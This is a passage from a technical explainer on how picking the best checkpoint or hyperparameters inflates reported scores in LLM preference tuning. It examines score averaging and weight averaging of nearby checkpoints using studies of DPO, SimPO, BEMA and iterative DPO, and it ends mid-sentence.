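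In preference tuning, quality can peak and then fall while the training loss or measured reward continues to improve. Suppose the last checkpoint's win rate is 8 points below the peak. On 805 prompts with rho = 0.5, the difference between two measured win rates near 50% has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so an 8-point decline would be easy to detect. Selecting an earlier checkpoint would bring a large real gain. The selected checkpoint's score would still be somewhat inflated, because several checkpoints near the peak would be almost equally good, and selection would tend to favor the one whose score was raised most by chance.

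This difference is an inference from research on overoptimization. A matched-half test on DPO or PPO checkpoints would measure it directly. The test should include both runs that continue past the peak and runs that stop near it, because the benefit of selection depends on how poor the last checkpoint is.

### The best model and the 75th-percentile model

Developers also select among hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training, such as beta and the learning rate. The best result from a large search shows what a method can achieve, but a developer with time for only a few runs may get a much worse result.

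Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured this difference for three preference-tuning methods in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO*, where the asterisk stands for the first part of names such as DPO and SimPO. The study appeared at a conference in 2025 as *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*.

One of the methods was their own variant, length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO), which divides each response's log-probability gain by its number of tokens:

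m = beta × [gain of chosen / length of chosen - gain of rejected / length of rejected]

Long responses therefore no longer produce larger margins just because they have more tokens. SimPO also divides by length, but it uses the policy's log-probabilities without a reference policy and subtracts a fixed target from the margin.

Ahrabian and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium model with many combinations of hyperparameters. They used one dataset of safety preferences for training and a different one for testing, and a separate reward model scored the responses. They then compared the methods' best models, and also their 75th-percentile models, which scored higher than 75% of the models trained with the same method. The table gives each method's share of wins in each pair. The shares don't add up to 100%, presumably because some comparisons were ties.

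| Methods compared | Best models | 75th-percentile models |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO and DPO | 51.1% and 47.5% | 54.3% and 44.3% |
| LN-DPO and DPO | 49.5% and 49.0% | 51.8% and 45.7% |
| SimPO and LN-DPO | 51.1% and 46.4% | 50.1% and 47.3% |

The best LN-DPO and DPO models scored practically the same, while the best SimPO model led DPO's by about 4 points. At the 75th percentile, LN-DPO led DPO by about 6 points and SimPO led it by 10. A relatively large share of DPO runs also ended up worse than the supervised model they started from. DPO's scores were higher on average at low values of beta, but they also varied more.

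The 75th percentile is still an optimistic target for a developer who can do only a few runs. If the developer picks settings at random from the same range, a single run has a 25% chance of matching or beating the 75th-percentile model, and the chance that at least one of four runs does so is 68%.

The comparison depends on which settings the search includes. Ahrabian and colleagues varied beta by a factor of 50 for DPO, but only by a factor of 3.5 for LN-DPO and 2.5 for SimPO, so some of DPO's apparent sensitivity may come from its wider range. A narrower search around good values of beta would raise DPO's 75th-percentile score without changing the method.

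The number of settings also differed between methods, with a full grid over the listed values giving 40 combinations for DPO, 48 for LN-DPO and 192 for SimPO. If all the settings were equally good, c_K would be 2.16 for DPO and about 2.73 for SimPO, so luck would inflate SimPO's best score more. The results come from one starting model and one reward model, so they support the claim that the best score is an incomplete summary more strongly than the claim that SimPO is the best method in general.

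### How a ranking by best scores goes wrong

Ranking methods by their best result can reverse the order that most users would experience. Suppose method A's true win rate averages 50% across settings, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and method B's averages 48%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of ten runs would average 51.5% for A and 54.2% for B. B would therefore rank first, although A would be the better choice for a single run with typical settings.

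B's best model in this example is good, and its score would hold up on new prompts. B is the better choice for a developer who can run the search. The ranking misleads only developers who expect a similar result without a search. Selection optimism is an additional problem that affects both groups, because part of a winning score disappears on new prompts however many runs a developer does.

Ahrabian and colleagues also criticize the common practice of tuning a new method and comparing its best version with a baseline at fixed settings. Most of the inflation from picking the best version cancels if both methods get the same number of attempts and their scores are equally noisy, but not if only one method is tuned. For example, suppose a new method and a baseline both have a true win rate of 50%. If the new method is tested at 20 settings and the baseline at one, with 805 prompts and rho =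 0.5, the new method would appear 2.3 points better on average.

Tuning can produce real gains larger than the inflation from picking the best checkpoint. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) added a beta parameter to two weaker preference-tuning methods, ORPO and ASFT, and tuned it. ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 result rose by 13.45 points and ASFT's by 8.27, which brought both level with established methods such as DPO. Picking the best score on 805 prompts could not plausibly explain gains that large, so the earlier ranking had depended heavily on how well each method was tuned.

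Differences between published methods are often much smaller. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes a method called CPO, which had the highest raw win rate of the methods compared on AlpacaEval 2, at 25.15% against 24.60% for DPO. That lead of 0.55 points amounts to about four of the 805 prompts, and with that many prompts, a win rate of 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. CPO led DPO by more on Arena-Hard, at 3.7 points, so the case for CPO depends more on that benchmark.

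Published standard deviations make such leads easier to judge. *AlphaPO* (2025), which introduces a method of the same name, reports them for the best runs of three methods. For one version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaPO's raw win rate was 47.64% and SimPO's was 46.54%, each with a standard deviation of 1.47 points across prompts. This is less than the 1.76 points in the 50% example, probably because AlpacaEval 2 can count an uncertain verdict as a fraction of a win. Even with this smaller value, the highest-scoring of ten equally good models would score 1.6 points too high at rho = 0.5, which is more than the 1.1-point gap between the two methods.

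Leaderboards in other fields have the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, Xu and colleagues estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was inflated by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation.

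## What does averaging the scores of checkpoints near the best one show?

Averaging the highest-scoring checkpoint's score with its neighbours' scores estimates the typical quality of that stretch of training, which can differ from the quality of the checkpoint that is released. If three consecutive checkpoints have true win rates of 50%, 53% and 49%, and a developer releases the middle one, the average is 2.3 percentage points below the released model's win rate, even with perfect measurement.

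The average is more useful than the best checkpoint's score to a researcher comparing two training methods. It reduces evaluation noise and depends less on which checkpoint happened to score highest. It can't reduce the effect of the random seed, because all the checkpoints come from the same run.

Score averaging uses existing scores and creates no new model. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) instead combines neighbouring checkpoints by averaging their weights or taking a vote among their answers to each question, and both methods change the answers that are scored.

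### How much of the winner's luck remains

Take again the ten equally good checkpoints, each scored with independent noise of 1.76 points. The winner's score is 2.7 points too high on average. The ten errors add up to zero on average, so the other nine scores are too low by a total of 2.7 points, or 0.3 points each. If the winner is not at either end of the run, it has two neighbours, and the average of the three scores is too high by

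(2.7 - 0.3 - 0.3) / 3 = 0.7 points

Leaving the winner out gives an average that is 0.3 points too low, because the neighbours are known to have lost. In general, averaging k of K equally good checkpoints, including the winner, leaves this share of the original excess:

(K - k) / (k × (K - 1))

With ten checkpoints, the share is 26% for a window of three and 11% for a window of five.

Scoring the best-scoring checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes the excess entirely. Chang and colleagues recommend settling on a checkpoint before running this independent test. The new score is still noisy, as the table shows. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and noise.

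| Estimate of the winner's quality | Average error, in points | Typical size of the error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's original score | +2.7 | 2.9 |
| Average of winner and two neighbours | +0.7 | 1.1 |
| Average of the two neighbours only | -0.3 | 1.2 |
| Winner's score on 805 fresh prompts | 0 | 1.8 |

In this example, the three-checkpoint average is biased but usually closer to the truth than one fresh score. A fresh score would have to use about 2,000 prompts to match the average's typical error. But this advantage depends on the checkpoints being equally good. If the winner's true score were 3 points higher than both neighbours', the average of the three true scores would be 2 points below the winner's. A fresh score measures only the winner, so it is safer for describing a model that is about to be released.

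A peak score from a small test can fall a lot on a fresh one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning for an agent, describes two peak scores, measured on about 36 questions, that fell from 66.7% to 55.6% and from 41.7% to 35.0% in a later evaluation with 500 samples. The report gives a margin of error of about 16 points for 36 questions and 4.4 points for 500. Picking the highest of several noisy scores would produce falls like these, though a different mix of questions could also have contributed.

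Choosing the window with the highest average reintroduces some of the upward bias. If a developer divides nine equally good checkpoints into three blocks of three and reports the highest block average, that average is 0.9 points too high. The calculation above avoids this bias only because the position of the highest-scoring checkpoint determines the window.

### Why three checkpoints are not three independent tests

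If the noise in any two scores has correlation rho, the variance of the average of k fixed checkpoints is

sigma² × (1 + (k - 1) × rho) / k

With three checkpoints and rho = 0.5, the variance of the average is two thirds of sigma², so the standard error falls by only 18%, from 1.76 points to 1.44. The table gives the reduction for other windows.

| Checkpoints averaged | rho = 0 | rho = 0.5 | rho = 0.9 |
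|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 18% | 3% |
| 5 | 55% | 23% | 4% |
| 10 | 68% | 26% | 5% |

At rho = 0.5, averaging checkpoints can reduce the standard error by at most 29%, because the error they share does not average out. Averaging three checkpoints reduces it by 18%, as does using 50% more prompts. The extra prompts require about 400 more responses from one checkpoint, whereas scoring two more checkpoints on all 805 prompts requires 1,610. Averaging is therefore more efficient only when the neighbouring checkpoints already have scores.

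Correlated noise also makes the winner's excess smaller. At rho = 0.5, the excess is 1.9 points instead of 2.7, and averaging the winner's score with those of two neighbours reduces it to 0.5. This assumes that every pair of checkpoints has the same correlation. In practice, neighbours probably share more noise than distant checkpoints, because their weights and answers are more alike. Some of the noise that raised the winner's score would then also raise its neighbours' scores, so averaging would remove less of the excess.

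### When the peak is real

If the winner sits at a real peak, averaging has the opposite bias, because the neighbours are worse models. Suppose quality falls by a times the squared distance from the peak, and checkpoints are a distance d apart. The winner loses nothing and each neighbour loses ad², so a three-checkpoint average understates the peak by

(ad² + 0 + ad²) / 3 = 2ad² / 3

If quality is 1.5 points lower one checkpoint away on each side, the average of the three checkpoints is 1 point too low. For any odd number of checkpoints k, the average is too low by ad² × (k² - 1) / 12, where ad² is the 1.5-point drop, so a window of five would make it 3 points too low. Halving the spacing of a three-checkpoint window would reduce the error to 0.25 points, but the closer checkpoints would also share more noise, so averaging would remove less of it.

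It is hard to tell a real peak from a lucky score by looking at the neighbours' scores. Among the ten equally good checkpoints with independent noise, the winner scores about 3 points more than each neighbour on average, so chance alone would produce a dip of that size on both sides. Scoring the winner and both neighbours on fresh prompts would show whether the dip persists.

Many peaks are also lopsided. If quality is 0.5 points lower just before the peak and 5.5 points lower just after it, the average of the three scores is 2 points below the peak, while the median is only 0.5 points below. Preference tuning can cause such drops. In Tang's DPO experiment, 50 more steps at the same settings reduced the banking score to almost zero. A window centred on the best checkpoint could therefore include a model too poor to release.

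When quality changes steadily, averaging a checkpoint's score with those of its neighbours on both sides doesn't bias the estimate of its quality, because the better neighbours offset the worse ones. The final checkpoint has only earlier neighbours, so this no longer holds. If quality is still rising by 0.5 points per checkpoint, the average of the last five checkpoints is 1 point below the quality of the final one.

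### Averaging late checkpoints in pretraining

The most careful test of score averaging comes from pretraining. Developers often try out datasets on small models and hope that the best dataset will also be best for a large model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested this in *Signal and Noise* (2025), using models trained on 25 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave the better score at 60 million parameters also did so at about 1 billion. They scored each model by the probability it gave to correct answers, either at its final checkpoint or averaged over its last few checkpoints.

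When datasets were ranked by average score over 30 tasks, the final checkpoints of the small and large models agreed on the order of 68.9% of dataset pairs. Averaging the small models' scores across checkpoints raised agreement to 70.7%, and doing so for both models raised it to 71.3%. The total gain is about seven of the 300 pairs that 25 datasets form. Of the 20 individual tasks in the main results, ten improved, five stayed the same and five became slightly worse, which conflicts with the paper's statement that all but two improved.

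Averaging also helped Heineman and colleagues predict the performance of a 13-billion-parameter model from smaller ones. The prediction error fell on 20 of 30 tasks, and for the average of all tasks it fell from 1.03% to 0.86%. For the average of six mathematics tasks, it fell from 11.33% to 2.30%, but on the programming benchmark HumanEval it rose from 7.71% to 8.85%.

Averaging scores over checkpoints reduces variation from both measurement error and real changes between checkpoints. Adding test questions reduces only the measurement error, so it doesn't always make scores as steady. Scores on a benchmark of about 30,000 generated questions still varied more from checkpoint to checkpoint than scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy, a science test.

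Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmark scores that varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs. Checkpoint variance can therefore warn of variance between runs with little extra compute, but averaging checkpoints does not remove the variance between runs.

These experiments always averaged the last checkpoints and never selected the best one. They show that averaging can reduce noise, but they don't measure how well it corrects the upward bias from picking the highest-scoring checkpoint.

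### Best scores and window averages in reinforcement learning

Reporting both the best score and an average shows how much a comparison depends on the best checkpoint. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both for agents trained on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from the environment, which the paper's own method, RePro, supplements with the agent's assessments of its progress. The average covers a late stretch of training called the convergence window. The table gives the success rates on 256 test tasks for GRPO, one of the baselines, and RePro's lead over it.

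| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO, best | GRPO, window average | RePro's lead, best | RePro's lead, window average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 66.4% | 62.8% | 7.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 3B | 50.0% | 44.5% | 21.9 points | 23.6 points |
| 7B | 73.3% | 64.0% | 5.6 points | 10.6 points |

RePro leads GRPO on both the best checkpoint's score and the average score of nearby checkpoints, but by different amounts. For the 7B model, its lead in best-checkpoint score is about half its lead in average score, because GRPO's best checkpoint is 9.3 points above GRPO's average.

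Evaluation noise probably can't explain all of that gap. With a success rate of 64% on 256 tasks, the standard error of a score is 3.0 points. If the noise were independent, the best of ten equally good checkpoints would be expected to score 4.6 points above the average, and the best of a hundred 7.5 points. Either the checkpoints really differed in quality or the run was past its peak by the time the window began. In both cases the average describes late training fairly, but a developer who kept the best checkpoint might have a better model than the average suggests.

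### The checkpoints around two released Copilot models

Consecutive good scores around the best checkpoint offer some of the same reassurance as an average. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) gives an example from two models that Microsoft released to suggest code edits. The first predicts edits both near the cursor and far from it, and the second also completes code at the cursor.

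Microsoft trained both with on-policy reinforcement learning. The policy generated eight responses for each task, and a combination of fixed rules and a language model judge gave each response a reward of 0 or 1. The judge assessed qualities such as whether an edit was useful and fitted the developer's intent, so this method is closer to preference tuning than training on mathematics answers is. However, it is neither DPO nor reinforcement learning on a learned reward model.

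To screen checkpoints, the developers used 19 test cases based on failures they had seen in internal testing. A language model marked each response as a pass or a fail. The developers first tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and then searched more finely around promising ones. If step 400 did well, for instance, they might test every tenth step from 350 to 450. They then evaluated the best candidates with four larger benchmarks, internal testing and experiments with users.

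In the two runs that produced the released models, every tested checkpoint passed at least 14 of the 19 cases. Each run also had consecutive checkpoints that passed 18 or more. The released checkpoints, from step 690 (19 passes) and step 590 (18 passes), each had the highest score in their run. Other experimental runs had lower averages and varied more.

A score based on only 19 cases is very noisy. If every checkpoint had a 90% chance of passing each case independently, it would pass 18 or 19 about 42% of the time and 14 or fewer about 4% of the time. Several dozen equally good checkpoints could therefore easily cover the whole range from 14 to 19. The finer search also makes a perfect score by chance more likely. Among 11 such checkpoints, at least one would get a perfect score about 80% of the time.

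Five high scores in a row are better evidence than the single highest score. Under the same assumptions, the chance that five particular consecutive checkpoints would all pass 18 or more cases is about 1%. But neighbouring checkpoints often give similar answers, so when one scores well by luck, its neighbours tend to as well. The sequence makes it less likely that the best checkpoint's score was an isolated accident, though it can't show that the checkpoint would do equally well on other cases.

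Microsoft used the 19 cases to screen for known failures and warned that the scores were not independent evidence of overall quality. Among nine versions of the second model that reached user experiments, the correlation between the number of passes and the amount of suggested code that users kept was only about 0.1. Averaging the pass counts would reduce noise, but the 19 cases would still not represent everything users do.

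### Is there evidence from preference tuning?

No published study appears to have measured the effect of averaging the scores of checkpoints near the best one in preference tuning. Studies more often select one checkpoint and report its score. For example, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) saves five equally spaced checkpoints per run, shortlists those whose validation rewards are statistically close to the best, and narrows the list using a reward corrected for length. It then scores the final choice on separate test data, which removes the upward bias from selecting on high scores without any averaging.

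Sometimes a developer needs to choose a single checkpoint. Tamine and colleagues tuned a policy on several data sources in turn, and the checkpoint chosen after each source became the starting model and reference policy for the next. They could have used an average score to estimate how good that stretch of training was, but they would still have needed a model to start the next one.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on DPO. Its rankings of DPO configurations on static benchmarks fluctuated more across checkpoints than the rankings it calls dynamic. The dynamic rankings usually became informative about 30% of the way through training. Averaging scores over checkpoints might steady the static rankings, but this is an inference from pretraining, where Heineman and colleagues found that smoothed scores from partly trained models predicted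 the final rankings better than single scores did.

Averaging also can't resolve disagreements between benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter models in the DPO study, the AlpacaEval ranking of configurations correlated negatively with the rankings from each of the other three chat evaluations. If a judge consistently favours one kind of answer, averaging won't remove that bias, because it affects every checkpoint in the window.

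The matched-half test that Chang and colleagues used could settle the question for DPO or PPO. A researcher would choose the best checkpoint using half of the prompts, then record its score on that half and the average of that score with those of neighbouring checkpoints. The researcher would then score the chosen checkpoint on the other half to see which of the two numbers was closer. The runs should include both sharp peaks and flat stretches.

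## Does averaging the weights of nearby checkpoints give a better or steadier model?

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints produces a new model, which a developer can test and release like any other. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, averaging usually makes results steadier and sometimes gives a better model than the last checkpoint. The direct evidence from preference tuning is limited to a few experiments with small models.

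If a weight has the values 0.10, 0.16 and 0.13 in three checkpoints, its value in the averaged model is their mean, 0.13. The averaged model takes no more memory or time to run than a single checkpoint.

### Why averaging can work

Near a minimum of the loss, random differences between minibatches keep pushing the weights to different sides of it. The average of the weights over many steps is closer to the minimum than the weights at a typical single step.

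The noisy quadratic model shows how much closer. It considers one weight, w, whose best value is w*, and a loss of a/2 × (w - w*)², where a is the curvature. Each training step makes the change

next w = w - lr × [a × (w - w*) + noise]

where lr is the learning rate and the noise has standard deviation s. Once the weight has settled near w*, its variance is about lr × s² / (2a), and further steps at the same learning rate do not reduce it. The average of N steps has a noise variance of only about s² / (a² × N), which keeps falling. But the average also includes the early steps. If training starts at a distance D from w*, the average lags behind by about D / (lr × a × N).

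Suppose that lr = 0.1, a = 1, s = 1 and D = 10. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance from w*.

| Estimate | After 50 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last value of the weight | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Average over all steps | 1.99 | 0.10 |
| Average with the lag removed | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The plain average is far worse than the last value at first but becomes better after about 450 steps. Starting the average later reduces the lag but leaves fewer steps to average.

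Successive steps also share much of their noise, so averaging 100 of them in this example reduces the variance only as much as averaging about six independent values would. The correlation between two values is 0.9 if they are one step apart, 0.35 at 10 steps and less than 0.01 at 50 steps, so averaging a few well-spaced checkpoints can reduce the variance as much as averaging many adjacent ones.

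A real model has many weights, and its loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. In a direction with a = 0.01, after 1,000 steps the last value would still be 37% of the original distance from w*, and the average would be 63% of that distance away. An average over a whole run can therefore still be far from w* in some directions when it is already close in others.

The quadratic model fits preference tuning less well than supervised fine-tuning. In the quadratic model, each weight has a best value, but the DPO loss for a pair has no minimum because it keeps falling as the margin grows. A lower preference loss also does not guarantee better responses. The quadratic model therefore gives a good reason to expect less random variation in the averaged weights, but not better responses.

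### Learning-rate decay as an alternative

Lowering the learning rate also reduces the noise. In the example, cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the variance of the last value to about a tenth, but raises the number of steps needed to halve the remaining distance from about 7 to 69. Developers therefore usually start with a high learning rate and lower it during the run.

Checkpoint averaging and learning-rate decay partly substitute for each other. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) note in *MaP* that an average of recent checkpoints approximates the model that decay would have produced. If the learning rate has already fallen close to zero, the last few checkpoints are nearly identical and averaging them changes little. Averaging helps most when the learning rate is constant or the checkpoints were saved before the decay was complete.

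### Removing the lag

Zhang and Ba used an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights only as a reference policy, but the same average can also serve as the final model. It avoids storing every checkpoint, because the software keeps one extra copy of the weights and, at each update, moves it a fraction b of the way towards the current weights. A small b smooths more but lags further behind. To reduce the lag, Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, propose the bias-corrected exponential moving average (BEMA):

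BEMA weights = moving average + c × (current weights - starting weights)

The correction comes from the quadratic model. Each step there is proportional to the distance from w*, apart from noise, so the total movement since the start gives the average distance:

w* ≈ average + (current w - starting w) / (lr × a × N)

After 50 steps in the example, the average is 1.99 too high. The weight has moved down by 9.95, and 9.95 / (0.1 × 1 × 50) is also 1.99, so the correction removes the lag exactly and leaves only noise, as in the last row of the table. Block and Zhang prove that no unbiased estimate can do better in this model.

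For a language model, measuring the curvature in every direction would take far too much memory, so BEMA multiplies the total movement of every weight by the same number, c, which shrinks as training goes on. This is a rough approximation, and if c is too large, it can push the weights well past the region where the quadratic model holds.

In the main experiments, Block and Zhang trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a large set of example answers, repeating each run with different seeds. They sampled 50 responses to each test question. BEMA reached higher peak accuracy than EMA or unaveraged training on GSM8K and the reading test BoolQ, and it needed fewer steps to reach a given accuracy. It also beat EMA on high-school questions from the MMLU benchmark. Performance on BoolQ collapsed when the correction was too strong.

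Averaging still helped with learning-rate decay, but BEMA with a constant learning rate gave the best results. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that averaging could replace decay in fine-tuning.

The tests used only 64 questions from BoolQ and 128 from GSM8K. If accuracy on individual questions has a standard deviation of 40 points, the average over 64 questions has a standard error of 5 points from the choice of questions alone, although part of this error cancels when two methods answer the same questions. Comparing peak scores also overstates each method's accuracy somewhat, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

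Some of the benefit may come from extrapolation rather than averaging. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, the BoolQ gains were especially large with the EMA switched off. BEMA then adds c times the total movement to the current weights, which moves them beyond the latest checkpoint without smoothing them.

These main experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. In preference tuning, the correction could do harm if the run is close to overoptimization, because it moves the averaged model further from the starting model than EMA would. This is an inference, and testing it would require scoring BEMA models throughout a DPO or PPO run.

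### BEMA in preference-training software

Developers can already use BEMA with DPO. TRL, a training library that supports DPO and other kinds of post-training, includes it as a callback, a piece of code that runs at set points during training. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* gives the default settings for step t as

b = (10 + t)^(-0.5) and c = (10 + t)^(-0.2)

with one update every 400 steps. These defaults need care in preference tuning, where runs are often short. A run of fewer than 400 steps would never update the average, so the "averaged" model would be identical to the starting model. The DPO runs in Tang's tool-calling experiment lasted only 100 or 150 steps.

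Longer runs can have a similar problem. One epoch of the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used takes about 2,660 steps, which allows six updates. By the formula, the starting model would still make up 83% of the moving average after the last update, and c would be 0.21. Even if the policy had reached its final weights before the first update, the BEMA model would have moved only 38% of the way towards them. It would look smoother because it had changed less, and a developer could mistake this for stability. More frequent updates would reduce the problem.

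TRL also has an experimental version, described in Hugging Face's *BEMA for Reference Model*, that uses BEMA weights as a moving reference policy for DPO. The description mistakenly advises users to turn BEMA off by setting the correction's exponent to zero. Any number to the power of zero is 1, so this setting gives the strongest correction.

Another experimental callback, Hugging Face's *MergeModelCallback*, merges the policy with a second model and can do so at every checkpoint. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental Features*, such tools may change or disappear in any release. Their availability makes experiments easier but is not evidence that averaging improves preference-tuned models.

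### Merging checkpoints from a SimPO run

*Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (Yu and Choi, 2025) reports the most direct test on preference data. Yu and Choi trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model with SimPO on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, saving 29 checkpoints over 28,641 steps. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, so they averaged only those matrices.

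Their method gives more weight to checkpoints with a lower training loss. Before scaling the weights to add up to 1, it sets each one to

(1 / loss) × p^(q^rank)

The checkpoint with the lowest loss has rank 0, the next has rank 1, and so on. The constants p and q control how quickly a checkpoint's weight in the average falls with rank. For five checkpoints with almost equal losses, p = 0.7 and q = 1.5 would give 32% of the weight to the first and 7% to the last.

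The score was half ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hate speech, and half TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The best merge combined five checkpoints, taking every third one.

| Model | Combined score | Best merge's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 44.35 | 4.85 points |
| Final checkpoint | 48.63 | 0.57 points |
| Latest checkpoint in the merge | 48.72 | 0.48 points |
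| Equal average of the same five | 48.91 | 0.29 points |
| Loss-weighted average | 49.20 | - |

In relative terms, the best merge scored 1.17% higher than the final checkpoint and 0.99% higher than the latest checkpoint in the merge. Yu and Choi give the same two percentages in their text but swap the baselines.

The gain came entirely from TruthfulQA, where the best merge answered about 17 more of the 817 questions correctly than the final checkpoint did, on the stricter of the benchmark's two scores. The merge was slightly worse on ToxiGen. Neither test measures how people would rate the model's own responses, so the result is weak evidence about its win rate.

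The way Yu and Choi chose the best merge also inflated its score. They first averaged the last 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 checkpoints equally, then tried checkpoints spaced further apart, and then weighted the checkpoints unequally in the most promising combinations. This produced at least a dozen merges, and they used the same benchmarks to pick the best one and to report its score. If 12 merges were equally good and the noise specific to each merge's score had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best would appear 0.33 points better than it was, on average.

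Noise of that size is plausible. When the evaluation was repeated on different hardware, the final checkpoint's score rose by 0.35 points to 48.98, which put it ahead of the latest checkpoint in the merge. The change in score from hardware alone was more than half of the best merge's lead over the final checkpoint.

On the second set of hardware, they also tested TIES and DARE, which discard some of the weight changes before combining the rest, and SLERP, which interpolates between weights along an arc. These 18 merges all scored 0.3% to 2.1% below the final checkpoint. The methods are not plain averaging, but the results show that combining checkpoints can also make a preference-tuned model worse.

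Weighting by loss is also hard to justify in preference tuning, because a checkpoint's training loss poorly predicts the quality of its responses. A fairer test would set the averaging weights in advance, then compare the weighted merge with the equal average and the final checkpoint on new prompts, over several runs.

### Averaging the reference policy in iterative DPO

Iterative DPO runs DPO in several rounds. After each round, the policy generates new responses, a judge or reward model labels them, and the next round trains on the new pairs. The policy from the previous round usually becomes the reference policy. If the policy learns a mistake from wrong labels in one round, the next round starts from a reference that already contains it.

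TPMM-DPO, a method from Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, uses a weighted average of the policies so far as the next reference policy. Mistakes from one round then make up only part of the reference. The method freezes the earlier policies and learns how much weight to give each one by minimizing

-log sigmoid(beta × [log p(chosen) - log p(rejected)]) - lambda × H

Here p is the averaged model's probability, and H measures how evenly the weights are spread. H is zero if one policy has all the weight, and ln 3 (about 1.10) if three policies have equal weights. Without the H term, the weights tend to collapse onto a single policy.

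Fu and Xue trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds on prompts about helpfulness, and deliberately reversed 10% of the labels. The table shows win rates in percent against the supervised model, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge.

| Next reference policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Equal average | 56.8 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Learned average | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |

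Ordinary iterative DPO peaked in the second round, but with either kind of averaging the model improved again in the third. On prompts from a different dataset, the third-round win rates were 51.1% for ordinary iterative DPO, 57.2% for the equal average and 58.7% for the learned one, so learning the averaging weights helped much less on these prompts.

The 68.4% win rate is somewhat inflated because Fu and Xue chose lambda from six values using the same win rates. With 1,000 test prompts and rho = 0.5, picking the best of six equally good settings would add about 1.3 points, far less than the 8.7-point lead over ordinary iterative DPO. The choice of lambda matters more to the comparison with equal averaging, because the other five values gave win rates between 63.0% and 67.1%, and the lowest was no better than the equal average. The published spreads of 0.3 to 0.7 points also seem to leave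 out variation from the choice of prompts, which alone would give a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The advantage depended on how many labels were wrong. The table gives the third-round win rates.

| Labels reversed | Previous policy | Learned average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With no reversed labels, ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round, but the learned average still led by 6.9 points. So its advantage can't come only from stopping label errors from building up. Keeping older policies in the reference may also have held the policy closer to its starting point. With 70% of labels reversed, both methods got worse from round to round, because averaging cannot supply the correct labels.

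The final model in TPMM-DPO is the policy from the last round, not an average. These results support averaging as a way to build a reference policy, similar to the moving reference in reinforcement learning, but they do not show that averaging the final policies would give a better model to release.

### Steadier scores in pretraining

Two studies from October 2025 give stronger evidence that averaging steadies scores, but both concern pretraining. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* averaged up to 20 neighbouring checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model. Over the last fifth of training, the unaveraged checkpoints had a mean score of 0.477 and a standard deviation of 0.006. Averaging raised the mean to as much as 0.483 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.004.

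The study's mathematical argument explains the reduced variation but not the higher mean score. If checkpoints are so close that the score changes almost linearly between them, the averaged model's score is close to the average of their scores. The averaged model can do better only if the score curves between the checkpoints, as it does near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss.

Wang and colleagues measured steadiness with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if later checkpoints always score higher than earlier ones and close to 0 if the order is random. Merging the last four checkpoints raised tau on 13 of 14 benchmarks. On CMATH, a set of Chinese mathematics problems, it rose from 0.220 to 0.700. Merging twelve checkpoints instead of four lowered tau on half of the benchmarks.

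Part of this improvement comes from the method itself. If a developer merges the last four checkpoints at every evaluation, two consecutive merged models share three checkpoints, which makes their scores more alike. A steadier curve makes a run easier to follow, but it does not show that the merged models are better.

Pretraining also changes the weights far more than preference tuning usually does. The noise-reduction argument should still apply to DPO and PPO, but the size of the effect may differ.

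### Separate runs and the model before alignment

Researchers also average models that are not neighbouring checkpoints, for different reasons.

| Models averaged | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Nearby checkpoints from one run | Reduce the noise from individual training steps |
| Final models from separate runs | Reduce differences between seeds or combine skills |
| Models from before and after preference tuning | Recover abilities that preference tuning weakened |

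Noise is more independent across separate runs than across checkpoints from one run, so averaging the weights of models from separate runs can also reduce the effect of the seed. *Model soups* (2022) made this approach popular for fine-tuned models. The approach requires several full training runs, and the final models' weights may be too far apart to average safely.

Mixing in the earlier model addresses the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities during preference tuning. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on its own highest-reward responses. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense performance improved at first and then declined. They then combined the models from before and after this training:

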